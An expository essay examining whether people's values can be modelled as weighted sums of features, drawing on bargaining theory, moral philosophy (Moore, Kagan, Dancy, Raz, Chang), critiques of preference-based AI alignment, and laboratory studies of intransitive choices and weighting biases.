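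Another reply accepts the linear utilities and points out that such agents don't mind risk. Suppose that each day a kitchen can make either ten cakes for Alice or eight for Bob, or else eight for Alice or ten for Bob, with equal probability. If they always split the kitchen's time equally, each gets an average of 4.5 cakes a day. If the kitchen always serves the person it can make ten cakes for, each gets an average of 5. Giving their utilities equal weight leads to the second policy, and both prefer it in advance. Ngo accepts this reasoning for ideal agents but worries about real ones, who can't foresee every situation or trust each other to keep the deal after a run of bad luck.

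Bargaining theory can choose a division when every division gives the same total utility. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. For ten cakes, this product is highest at five each, and multiplying Alice's utility by a thousand doesn't change the answer. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, also gives five each. Neither solution requires comparing utilities between people, but Peitler and Schlag point out that neither can come from a single group preference that satisfies expected utility theory. The Nash solution can also reward threats. If Alice could destroy twenty of Bob's other cakes without losing anything herself, and would do so if talks failed, the Nash solution would give her all ten.

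*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues that bargainers should be able to pay each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens and, using figures from the comments, Alice can exchange each token for a penny and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, both bargaining solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. They would both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice a share of the billion dollars. If Alice and Bob value money linearly and have enough of it to pay for any change in the division, both solutions maximise the total in money and split the gain equally.

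The same method works for the town. Moving from plan B to plan C costs Ana $600 and benefits Ben by $950. He could pay her $600 to cover her loss and still be $350 better off. The weighted sum finds the plan with the largest total, but it doesn't determine who gets the remaining $350. Dividing that money is the cake problem again, and an equal split needs its own defence. One commenter on the essay doubted that half of the billion dollars was a fair share for Alice, since an equal split gives Bob no credit for his much better exchange rate. The essay's author replied that the money exists only if both agree, so each contributes equally to it.

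## Philosophical cases against adding up values

### Organic unities

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. His example was someone looking at a beautiful object.

Moore thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, while the same object with nobody aware of it has little or none. Awareness is not worth much by itself either, because it is also part of every other experience, and some of those are worthless or bad even when their objects are neutral. So the value of the whole is greater than the sum of the values of its parts. Moore called a whole *organic* if its value differs from that sum.

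Suppose an unseen beautiful object is worth 1, awareness of something neutral is worth 1, and awareness of the beautiful object is worth 50. Weights of 1 and 1 give the last case a score of 2 instead of 50. Curved functions would give the same score, because each feature is either present or absent, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Linear and additive utility are therefore equivalent for yes-or-no features, and neither can represent the values in Moore's example.

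Moore's own view amounts to a weighted sum with extra terms for combinations, so it doesn't rule out weights altogether. He insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. A group of two stones has the number two, he pointed out, but neither stone does. In the example, the object and the awareness would keep their weights of 1, and the whole would add another 48. The extra term has to describe the relation between the object and the awareness, because a product of the two features would also count a painting in a locked vault and a guard outside staring at the wall.

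Moore thought that two bad things could make a whole much worse than their sum, and that indifferent things could make a valuable whole. He was less sure that adding something bad could make a whole better, but he later used punishment as an example. Heathwood (2013) explains in *Organic Unities* that Moore held that a wrongdoer's wickedness followed by suffering can be less bad than the wickedness alone, although the suffering is also bad.

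Malicious pleasure, by contrast, seems to make a whole worth less than the sum of its parts. If a victim's suffering is worth −5 and a spectator's enjoyment of it is worth 2, adding them gives −3, which implies that the enjoyment makes things better. Most people would say that it makes things no better, and probably worse. Kant's theory avoids the problem because it counts happiness as good only in someone with a good will. Moore couldn't give this answer because he believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and the spectator's pleasure might be intrinsically just like pleasure in someone's good fortune.

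Heathwood also discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if the days in each have the same total value. To represent this view with weights, we only have to drop the assumption that every day counts equally and give later days more weight. For example, with weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, days worth 1, 2 and 3 score 6.8 in rising order and 6.4 in falling order.

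Others hold that variety matters, so that a day of hiking and a day of reading, in either order, are better than two days of hiking or two of reading. No additive function can represent this. The two varied lives contain, between them, the same first days and the same second days as the two monotonous ones, so the totals for the two pairs must be equal. (Critics reply that variety is only a means of avoiding boredom. If they are right, boredom should be the feature.)

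### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975 James Rachels did this for killing and letting die. Smith drowns his cousin. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds him already drowning and stands by while he dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, because Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. He also inferred that if typical killings are worse, other factors must be responsible.

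Rachels in effect used the pair to measure a weight and got zero. Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that this inference works only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every such pair. He traced this requirement to the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. One could describe another equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan also asked why the factors should add up rather than multiply or combine in some other way.

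Multiplication would not explain Rachels's pair. If killing doubled the wrongness of an act, Smith would still have acted worse than Jones. But if an act is exactly as bad as its worst aspect, and malice rates 10, killing 8 and letting die 3, then Smith's and Jones's acts both rate 10. Without the malice, the killing would rate 8 and the letting die 3, so killing would be much worse.

Philosophers still dispute such pairs. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill contrasts pairs like Rachels's with his own, in which killing seems worse, and concludes that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. If Kagan is right, both intuitions could be correct about their own cases. If they are, wrongness isn't additive over these factors.

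An analyst who fits weights can make the same mistake as Rachels. Cara's utility is housing × parks − tax, so in a town with no new housing she gains nothing from another hectare of park. An analyst who asked her only about that town would give parks a weight of zero. In a town with 500 new homes, though, she would accept a tax rise of up to $500 for the same hectare. Kagan's argument means that one comparison can't establish a weight unless we already have reason to think the feature counts the same elsewhere. We can get that reason by repeating the comparison in different surroundings. The argument doesn't prove that people's values are like Cara's.

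### Holism about reasons

Moore holds that a part keeps the same value in any whole it belongs to. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, he defends *holism*, the doctrine that a consideration that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

Dancy starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy argues that the drug removes the usual reason rather than outweighing it. He gives similar examples about action. For instance, the illegality of an act is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the aim is to protest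 against the law.

Some examples of this sort show only that someone has chosen the wrong features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with the funniness of a remark, which can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or neither. A joke that amuses guests at a dinner party may hurt someone at a funeral. If the features are amusement and hurt, their weights can stay the same in both places. Like funniness, wood and bricks were means, which is why their weights changed with the chooser's project.

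W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of duty allows a defence along these lines. In Dancy's example, his son Hugh is expecting him in London. That expectation gives Dancy a reason to go only because he promised, so its force as a reason can vary from case to case while the duty to keep promises stays fixed.

Dancy therefore aims his other examples at the features that are supposed to be fixed. He asks what follows if he has promised not to keep his next three promises. It would also be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow as he works, but Dancy denies that this is any reason to do it.

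Suppose that wiping someone's brow is normally worth 2 and that wiping the torturer's is worth 0. The formula

2 × wiping − 2 × wiping a torturer's brow

gives the right total both times. Someone who thinks like Moore would read it as a kindness that keeps its value of 2, in a whole that is bad enough to cancel it. Dancy would say that there was never anything to cancel. The two readings agree on every total, so no ranking of acts can tell them apart, and anyone who only wants the formula to rank acts correctly need not choose between them.

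When a feature reverses direction, preferential independence fails, as it did for the buyer who wanted cheap Toyotas and expensive BMWs. Holism therefore threatens additive utility in general. But holism claims only that any reason *could* behave differently somewhere. Some features may still count the same way in every case that actually comes up, and a council choosing between three plans doesn't need weights that hold in every conceivable town.

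The inference from reasons for belief to moral reasons is also less convincing than the drug example. Dancy claims only that we should presume moral reasons work like other reasons, and some possible exceptions are hard to dismiss. For example, an animal's pain seems to count against causing it, whatever else is true.

### Finer features

The natural reply to all these examples is to add a feature for whatever makes the difference. This works neatly in a case that Graham Oddie took from Kant, in which happiness makes things better in a virtuous person and worse in a vicious one. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the four combinations of virtue and happiness the values in the table, where 1 means that a feature is present.

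| Person | Value | Virtue | Happiness | Just deserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No weights on virtue and happiness can produce these values. With an additive function, the top and third rows would have the same total as the other two, but their total is 8 and the other two add up to 4. Oddie solves this by replacing happiness with "just deserts", which is present when people are as happy as they deserve to be. A weight of 4 on virtue and 2 on just deserts then reproduces the whole column. There are still only two features, and each weight still expresses a priority that someone with Kant's view would recognise as their own.

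This doesn't always work. Suppose someone thinks that a virtuous person's happiness is worth 6 and that the other three combinations of virtue and happiness are worth nothing. Any two independent yes-or-no features arrange the four cases in a square, and an additive function gives the square's two diagonals equal totals. Here one diagonal totals 6 and the other totals 0, so no such pair of features can produce these values. We need a separate feature for the combination of virtue and happiness.

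In Heathwood's account, Michael Zimmerman answers the malicious pleasure case by removing a value instead of adding a feature. Zimmerman argues that merely "being pleased" is too unspecific to have value, and that only being pleased about some particular fact can be good or bad. If so, the value of 2 assigned to the spectator's pleasure doesn't belong in the sum.

Brown takes this kind of reply as far as it can go. He treats a possible state of the world as a proposition and its parts as less specific propositions that follow from it. He argues that many supposed counterexamples count something twice because their parts overlap. In the crudest form of additivity, "X and Y" is always worth X plus Y. But "X and X" is just X, so X would be worth twice itself, which is possible only if everything has a value of zero.

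If we only add parts that don't overlap, any values can be additive. The smallest parts turn out to be propositions that rule out a single state, so there are exactly as many of them as there are states. Take Cara's scores of 5, 3 and −1 for the council's three plans. The smallest parts are "not A", "not B" and "not C", and plan A consists of "not B" and "not C". That gives three equations in three unknowns:

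- "not B" + "not C" = 5
- "not A" + "not C" = 3
- "not A" + "not B" = −1

The solution is −1.5 for "not A", 0.5 for "not B" and 4.5 for "not C". Brown concludes that additivity is a non-issue for propositions, because it doesn't restrict the values of complete states, which are the only values that matter in practice. He thinks it does matter for physical things, whose parts can exist separately. For instance, a painting may be good because its two halves contrast, though neither half shows any contrast when hung alone.

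Brown's result is correct, but it is little use to someone who wants a formula for Ana's or Cara's goals. The value of "not C" came from Cara's scores, so it predicts no better than giving every state its own feature. Brown acknowledges that values worked out this way don't explain the values of wholes, and says he is not defending the view that they do.

A more modest list of combinations might still allow predictions, but it grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of all sizes, counting single features. Twenty features form over a million. According to the abstract of Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), particularists, who are sceptical of moral principles, hold that no finite statement captures when a feature gives us a reason. If so, no finite list of combinations would cover all possible cases. Even philosophers who defend moral principles generally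 agree that an endless list of "this combination or that one" wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

Adding combinations also changes what the weights mean. With virtue, happiness and their product as features, the values in the table are

2 + 2 × virtue − 2 × happiness + 4 × virtue × happiness.

The weight on happiness is −2, which looks like hostility to happiness. But if we record vice instead of virtue, the same values become

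4 − 2 × vice + 2 × happiness − 4 × vice × happiness,

and the weight on happiness is 2. Nothing about the person's values has changed. The weight now gives the effect of happiness when the other feature is absent, and which case counts as "absent" is up to whoever designs the list. An official who published these weights as a statement of priorities would mislead people either way.

Dancy has a related objection to principles that add conditions to handle exceptions. Suppose having promised is a reason to act, unless the act is immoral or the promise was made under threat. We could say the real reason is "I promised, the act isn't immoral and nobody threatened me". But the absence of a threat only allows the promise to count and doesn't itself count in favour of keeping it. Dancy thinks the combination of conditions only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among them. This is a good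 objection to using the combination as an explanation. It has less force against using it to predict choices, because a condition can help with prediction without being a reason.

### Incommensurability

The cases so far have all had a complete ranking for the formula to reproduce. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang are the philosophers best known for arguing that there sometimes isn't one. Gita cares about housing and parks. Plan P would bring 400 homes and one hectare of park, and plan Q would bring 100 homes and four hectares. She doesn't think either plan is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to P, however small, would make it better than Q. But when the council adds ten homes to P, she is sure that the new version is better than the old one, yet she still doesn't think it is better than Q. So the original P is neither better than Q, nor worse, nor equally good.

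This *small-improvement argument* is a problem for every utility function, including curved ones, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Raz treats the pattern as the sign that options are incommensurable. Chang agrees that neither plan is better and that they aren't equally good, but argues that they are still comparable because they can be "on a par". Other philosophers suspect that "better" is vague here, or that Gita doesn't know what she prefers.

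A defender of weights can give up the complete ranking and let Gita have a set of weight vectors instead of one. Suppose she puts weight p on parks and 1 − p on housing, and her set includes every p from 0.4 to 0.6. A hectare is then worth between 67 and 150 homes. One option is better than another only if it scores higher under every vector in the set.

| | Score at p = 0.4 | Score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
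| P | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| P with ten more homes | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| Q | 2.20 | 2.80 |

The improved P beats the old P on every vector, but neither version beats Q on all of them. The set therefore reproduces Gita's judgements exactly. It also predicts that P will overtake Q once P has gained more than 150 homes.

The range of possible weights in a questionnaire looks similar, but it represents what the analyst doesn't know and shrinks as the respondent answers questions. Gita's range could stay the same however many questions she answers.

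In the proof of the linear theorem, completeness ensured that half of an improvement is an improvement, and that improvements fill an entire side of a plane. If we drop completeness but assume the first of these directly, the improvements may form a narrower cone. Many planes then have the cone on one side. Each gives a weight vector, and a change is an improvement exactly when it scores above zero on all of them. Translation invariance still holds, so the reply doesn't help with organic unities. Every vector in Gita's set still gives a hectare the same weight in a crowded town as in an empty one.

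There is also a practical problem. Suppose Gita has the improved P and swaps it for Q, which she doesn't consider worse, then swaps Q for the old P, which she doesn't consider worse than Q. She has lost ten homes for nothing in return. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but then her choice depends on what she gave up earlier as well as on what is on offer. The set also has suspiciously sharp boundaries, since it is hard to believe that 0.4 belongs in it and 0.399 doesn't. And if the council has to choose between P and Q today, the set doesn't determine which one it should choose.

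### Utility and human values

Critics have raised similar objections in artificial intelligence, where researchers often train systems to maximise a score that stands for what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, and satisfying them as the goal of both rational people and well-behaved machines.

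Their case rests partly on incommensurability. A single utility function assumes complete preferences, and they suggest representing utilities as vectors or intervals instead. Intervals are the cruder of the two. Gita's scores run from 2.20 to 2.80 for the old P and from 2.24 to 2.86 for the improved one, so if we rank options only when their intervals don't overlap, we can't even say that ten extra homes are an improvement. With the set of weight vectors, we avoid this problem by comparing the two plans one vector at a time.

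Tan and colleagues also argue that preferences aren't basic. People construct them from reasons and values, using concepts such as cruelty or generosity that both describe and judge an act. A utility function records the resulting ranking but not the reasons behind it. A defender of the formula can accept much of this. Tan and colleagues themselves suggest that systems could learn evaluative concepts as input features for decisions, and the formula can put weights on such features. But most of the moral judgment would then be in the feature map, which determines what counts as cruel or kind. For instance, whether Dancy's torturer example refutes a fixed weight on kindness would depend on whether wiping the torturer's brow counts as kind.

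Another objection is that a reward based only on the current state can't represent preferences about how things unfold over time, such as wanting a promise to be kept. A defender can reply that the state vector may include the relevant history, though this makes the list of features longer.

The defender has more trouble with the claim that preferences change and depend on context. One set of weights can describe a person's priorities for a particular decision without describing their values in general. Similarly, Tan and colleagues think that learning a reward function is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. For AI systems with a broader role, they propose standards suited to that role, such as those of a good assistant, which everyone affected would negotiate and agree on.

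They describe their arguments as brief and not meant to be decisive. The proposal also still requires some weighing of values. An assistant that ought to be both honest and kind will sometimes have to give up some of one for the other, and whoever writes its standards must either decide how much or leave that to the assistant's judgement.

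## Laboratory experiments on how people make trade-offs

### Choices that go in circles

No utility function, linear or curved, can fit a person who reliably prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and adding features doesn't help. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) investigated whether he could reliably produce such cycles in some people in the laboratory, and under what conditions. He did not study whether people's preferences are usually intransitive.

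His first experiment used five gambles, each with one prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table, and the better chance when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already tended to follow this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen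 gambles for real money.

The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight participants showed such cycles, and Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One participant told him that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the chances of winning were close, and the one with the better chance when they weren't. Tversky asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, and he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

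In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students passed the screening. Tversky then gave each of them five new applicants, spaced according to the size of the ability difference that student seemed to ignore. About 31 per cent of all triples of applicants were circular, compared with the 20 per cent expected under the best-fitting transitive model. When shown his circular choices, one student said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule that would produce them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

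The rule is to decide by the most important feature, unless the difference on that feature is too small to matter, in which case the other features decide. This makes sense for an employer who knows that a three-point gap in test scores means little. The rule is absolute priority with a threshold, and the threshold causes the circular preferences, because several differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that is large enough to matter.

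People's preferences can also form a cycle even when they consider every feature. Suppose Hugo compares plans feature by feature. He squares the difference in housing, measured in hundreds of homes, and weighs it against the difference in tax, measured in hundreds of dollars. The council offers him 100 homes with a $100 tax rise, 200 homes with $250, or 300 homes with $400. Between the first and second plans, the extra housing counts for 1 and the extra tax for 1.5, so he prefers the first. The differences between the second and third plans are the same, so he prefers the second. Between the first and third plans, the extra housing counts for 4 and the extra tax for 3, so he prefers the third.

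Tversky studied people like Hugo, who turn each difference between options into an advantage or disadvantage and add these up. He proved that with three or more features, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if every advantage or disadvantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. Their preferences then fit an additive utility function. (With two features, the rules that convert differences into advantages can be curved, but must have the same shape.) So a person who compares options side by side in this way either chooses exactly as if scoring each one separately or has intransitive preferences somewhere. Side-by-side comparison is natural because judging the gap in intelligence between two candidates is easier than judging one candidate's intelligence and stability together.

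### Circles or changes of mind?

Tversky's test counts a person as preferring x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show how this can mislead with a story about a student who meets his adviser in different places. Two thirds of the time, the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, and she chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre equally often. Tversky's test would count her preferences as circular. But she always picks whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching that day, so her ranking is transitive on any given day and only changes between days.

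Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that a person has a transitive ranking at every moment but the ranking may change over time. This hypothesis still limits how often a person can choose e over a. Any ranking that puts e above a must reverse at least one of the four links between them (a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e). Tversky's first participant reversed these links 25, 15, 20 and 15 per cent of the time, which adds up to 75 per cent, so the participant should have chosen e over a at most 75 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 85 per cent, but with 20 choices per pair, the excess is only two choices. The full test, which covers all ten pairs, gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain the violations.

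By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants was significantly intransitive. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that with the right one his own criterion leaves only one significant case. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student failed the test on both cash sets, and nobody failed it on the third.

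This supports transitivity more than it supports fixed weights. If someone's ranking changes from one choice to the next, no single weight vector describes their preferences, even if each ranking is transitive. At best, they have a range of weight vectors and act on a different one each time.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, came to a different conclusion from much of the same data. They took Tversky's results and four replications and fitted two models that allow circles, one with a threshold and one that adds up advantages as Hugo does. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model was one that predicts circles, and it fitted well. Earlier studies could still fail to reject transitivity, because 20 choices per pair are often too few to rule out either kind of model. Ranyard and colleagues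 point out that analysts have found well-fitting models of both kinds for five of the six participants in whom Tversky saw circles.

Response times can also help separate circular preferences from noise, because people tend to choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, combined response times with choice frequencies in two datasets. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity were genuine, meaning that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

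It also helps to design better gambles. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three amounts with equal probability:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9
- B pays $1, $6 or $8
- C pays $3, $5 or $7

Suppose three lotteries, A, B and C, each pay $5 on average. If we draw from two at once, A pays more than B five times out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A person whose utility is linear in money would be indifferent between them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built pairs of lotteries on this principle and found that such a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices.

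Genuine circles of preference count against the weighted sum and every other utility function, and a better questionnaire wouldn't remove them. But experimenters have to look for them among options that are nearly tied. When Tversky doubled the steps in probability between neighbouring gambles, the number of students showing his screening pattern fell from 13 out of 36 to 6. I expect a weighted sum to be wrong about Hugo's choices much more often when the plans are close than when they are very different.

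### Weights that ignore the range

In the next group of experiments, people state their weights directly. When the council found that no site could hold more than two hectares of park, Ana's canonical weight on parks had to drop from 0.60 to 0.375. But people adjust their weights far too little when a range changes like this.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). They varied the ranges and obtained weights either by asking people directly for ratios of importance or by inferring them from people's judgements with a regression. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment that the theory requires, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The regression weights adjusted more than the direct ratios, but still less than the theory requires.

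Suppose Ana, with an index of 0.34, made about a third of the necessary change and lowered her weight on parks to 0.52. If her other two weights kept their proportions, the analyst would conclude that she would give up 275 homes for a hectare of park, when her real rate is 150. The analyst would also rank the shrunken plan B above plan C, although Ana prefers C.

Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared direct importance ratings with swing weights and trade-off questions in two experiments. The range sensitivity index ran from 0.12 to 0.78, so the choice of method matters a great deal, but no result reached 1.

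Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found that people barely adjusted their weights when the range of alternatives changed. They suggested that people may already have a plausible range in mind when they say how important something is, and see no reason to revise it when options are added or removed. If so, analysts could use that intuitive range to interpret the weights. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others.

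Range insensitivity is mostly a problem with how the question is asked. Someone with perfectly stable trade-off rates could still give the same "importance" rating every time, because the question doesn't mention a range. Swing weighting is meant to help by including the range in the question. The regression results are harder to dismiss, because nobody asked those participants to rate importance and their implied trade-off rates still changed with the range. This is some evidence against fixed weights, but it is imperfect because people may also adjust how they use a rating scale to suit the options in front of them.

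### Splitting a feature in two

Suppose the council's survey lists playgrounds and woodland separately instead of parks. The plans are the same, so Ana's weights on the two should add up to her old weight on parks. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people's weights usually add up to more. Their participants all weighted the same three objectives, described using three, four, five or six attributes in total. The parts described in more detail got significantly higher weights. This happened with several methods, though less with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

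*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers one explanation, that people start by dividing the weight equally among the features and then adjust it too little. With three features on Ana's list, parks start at a third, and moving halfway to her true weight of 0.60 takes her to 0.47. If the list splits parks into playgrounds and woodland, those two features start at a quarter each, or 0.50 together, and moving halfway takes her to 0.55. The paper's model reverses this calculation to estimate the bias and correct for it.

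The experiments may be less informative about individuals than they seem. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. Averages tend towards even weights even when each person's weights are uneven. For example, if one person's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and another's are 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which describes neither person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen used data from earlier experiments to show how averaging can produce different phenomena.

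Splitting is a problem with how people are asked for their weights. The formula itself works equally well with one feature for parks or two. But splitting gives whoever writes the list some control over the result. An official who wants a greener plan could get one by dividing parks into several features and leaving housing as one.

### Answers that depend on the starting point

In a trade-off question, the analyst asks how much of one feature would just make up for a change in another, without using the word "importance", and calculates the weights from the answers. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reports that these answers aren't stable either.

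The 336 participants, from six European countries, considered apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. Each participant compared the feature that mattered most to them with the other two, and did the same with the feature that mattered least. Both sets of comparisons included the one between the most and least important features. If a participant's answers all followed from a single weight vector, both sets would give the same weights.

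| Feature | Mean weight, comparing with the most important | Mean weight, comparing with the least important |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

The top feature has 2.2 times the weight of the middle one in the first column, but only 1.7 times in the second. For one participant, the middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two methods. Sun and colleagues attribute these differences to anchoring. People adjust a feature upwards from its worst level until the two options seem equally good, but they stop too soon. Whichever feature they adjust, top or middle, then looks more valuable than it is, because a small amount of it seems to make up for a lot.

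Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of comparisons, which gave a top weight of 0.581 and a middle weight of 0.299, and say this reduces the bias. The compromise is sensible, but the experiment can't show that it is more accurate, because nobody knows the participants' true weights and a method that compromises between two sets of answers will give weights between the two.

The shifts in the averages are small, and anchoring is a fault in the questions. But the same person's answers to different sets of questions can imply different weights, so an analyst who asks only one set will get a weight vector without learning that another set would have given a different one.

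### Refusing to trade

Some people won't name a trade-off rate. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests. They counted a value as protected if the person thought no benefit, however great, could justify the act.

Baron and Spranca found that protected values often came with *quantity insensitivity*, meaning that people thought it just as bad to destroy a little as to destroy a lot. An infinite weight on hectares of forest would account for people's refusal to accept any finite gain in exchange for a loss, but it would not account for this insensitivity, because each extra hectare lost would outweigh everything else. Baron and Spranca attribute protected values to rules about actions. People object to taking part in the destruction, regardless of how much forest is left. In the formula, this objection belongs to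 a yes-or-no feature of the agent's own conduct, or to a constraint.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, studied how people judge someone who faces a *taboo trade-off*, which sets a sacred value against a secular one such as money. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a child's transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. In another version he had to choose between two children, a *tragic trade-off* between sacred values, and participants thought better of him if he took a long time.

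The formula doesn't specify how long people take to calculate, so these reactions don't contradict it, but they do give people a reason to hide their trade-off rates. For example, someone who believes that decent people don't put a price on a child's life may refuse to name one in a survey and still vote against a tax rise that would pay for another ambulance.

These refusals seem to be less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases where the benefits might be large enough to justify the trade, and many then gave up the claim that the value was absolute. People were also more willing to trade if the harm was small and unlikely. An agent who maximised expected utility with an infinite weight on the forest couldn't do this, because even a one-in-a-million chance of harming it would be an infinite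 expected loss. She would have to spend her whole life avoiding tiny risks to the forest. Tetlock has argued that people accept a taboo trade-off more easily when someone redescribes it as a tragic one, for instance by pointing out that the hospital's other needs include saving other patients.

I would not treat the answer "no amount of money" as a measurement of a weight. For some people it is a real constraint, and an analyst should represent it as one, but others would revise their answer if given a reason to in the questionnaire.

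### Adding or averaging?

From the 1960s onwards, the psychologist Norman Anderson studied how people combine several pieces of information into one judgement. In his *information integration theory*, a person gives each piece of information a subjective value, combines the values by some rule, and turns the result into a response, such as a rating. In a typical experiment, participants read a few adjectives describing a stranger and rated how much they would like that person. Anderson wanted to know whether the combining rule was addition.

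He used *factorial designs*, in which every level of one factor appears with every level of another. Suppose the first adjective is either very good (worth 10) or very bad (−10), and the second is either mildly good (4) or very good (10). If people add the two values, changing the second adjective from mildly good to very good raises the rating by 6, whatever the first adjective is. On a graph with one line for each first adjective, the lines are parallel.

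Averaging also gives parallel lines. Suppose people average the adjectives with a neutral initial impression, which is worth 0 and counts as much as one adjective. Changing the second adjective then raises the rating by 2, whatever the first adjective is. An experiment can distinguish the rules only if it includes descriptions with no second adjective.

| Description | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
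| Very good | 10 | 5 |
| Very good, mildly good | 14 | 4.7 |
| Very bad | −10 | −5 |
| Very bad, mildly good | −6 | −2 |

The mildly good adjective raises both ratings by 4 if people add the adjectives' values, but if they average them, it raises the bad person's rating and lowers the good person's.

Anderson tested this in *Averaging versus Adding as a Stimulus-Combination Rule in Impression Formation* (1965). People described by two very good adjectives and two mildly good ones got slightly lower ratings than people described by the two very good ones alone, which favours averaging. But four very good adjectives produced a higher rating than two, and a plain average would have stayed the same. The neutral first impression explains the increase, because it counts for less as adjectives are added. With the numbers above, two very good adjectives average 20/3, or 6.7, and four average 40/5,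 or 8. Adding two mildly good adjectives to two very good ones lowers the average to 28/5, or 5.6.

Averaging would rank the council's plans in the same order as linear utility. Every plan has a figure for housing, parks and tax, so the total weight is always the same and averaging only changes the scale.

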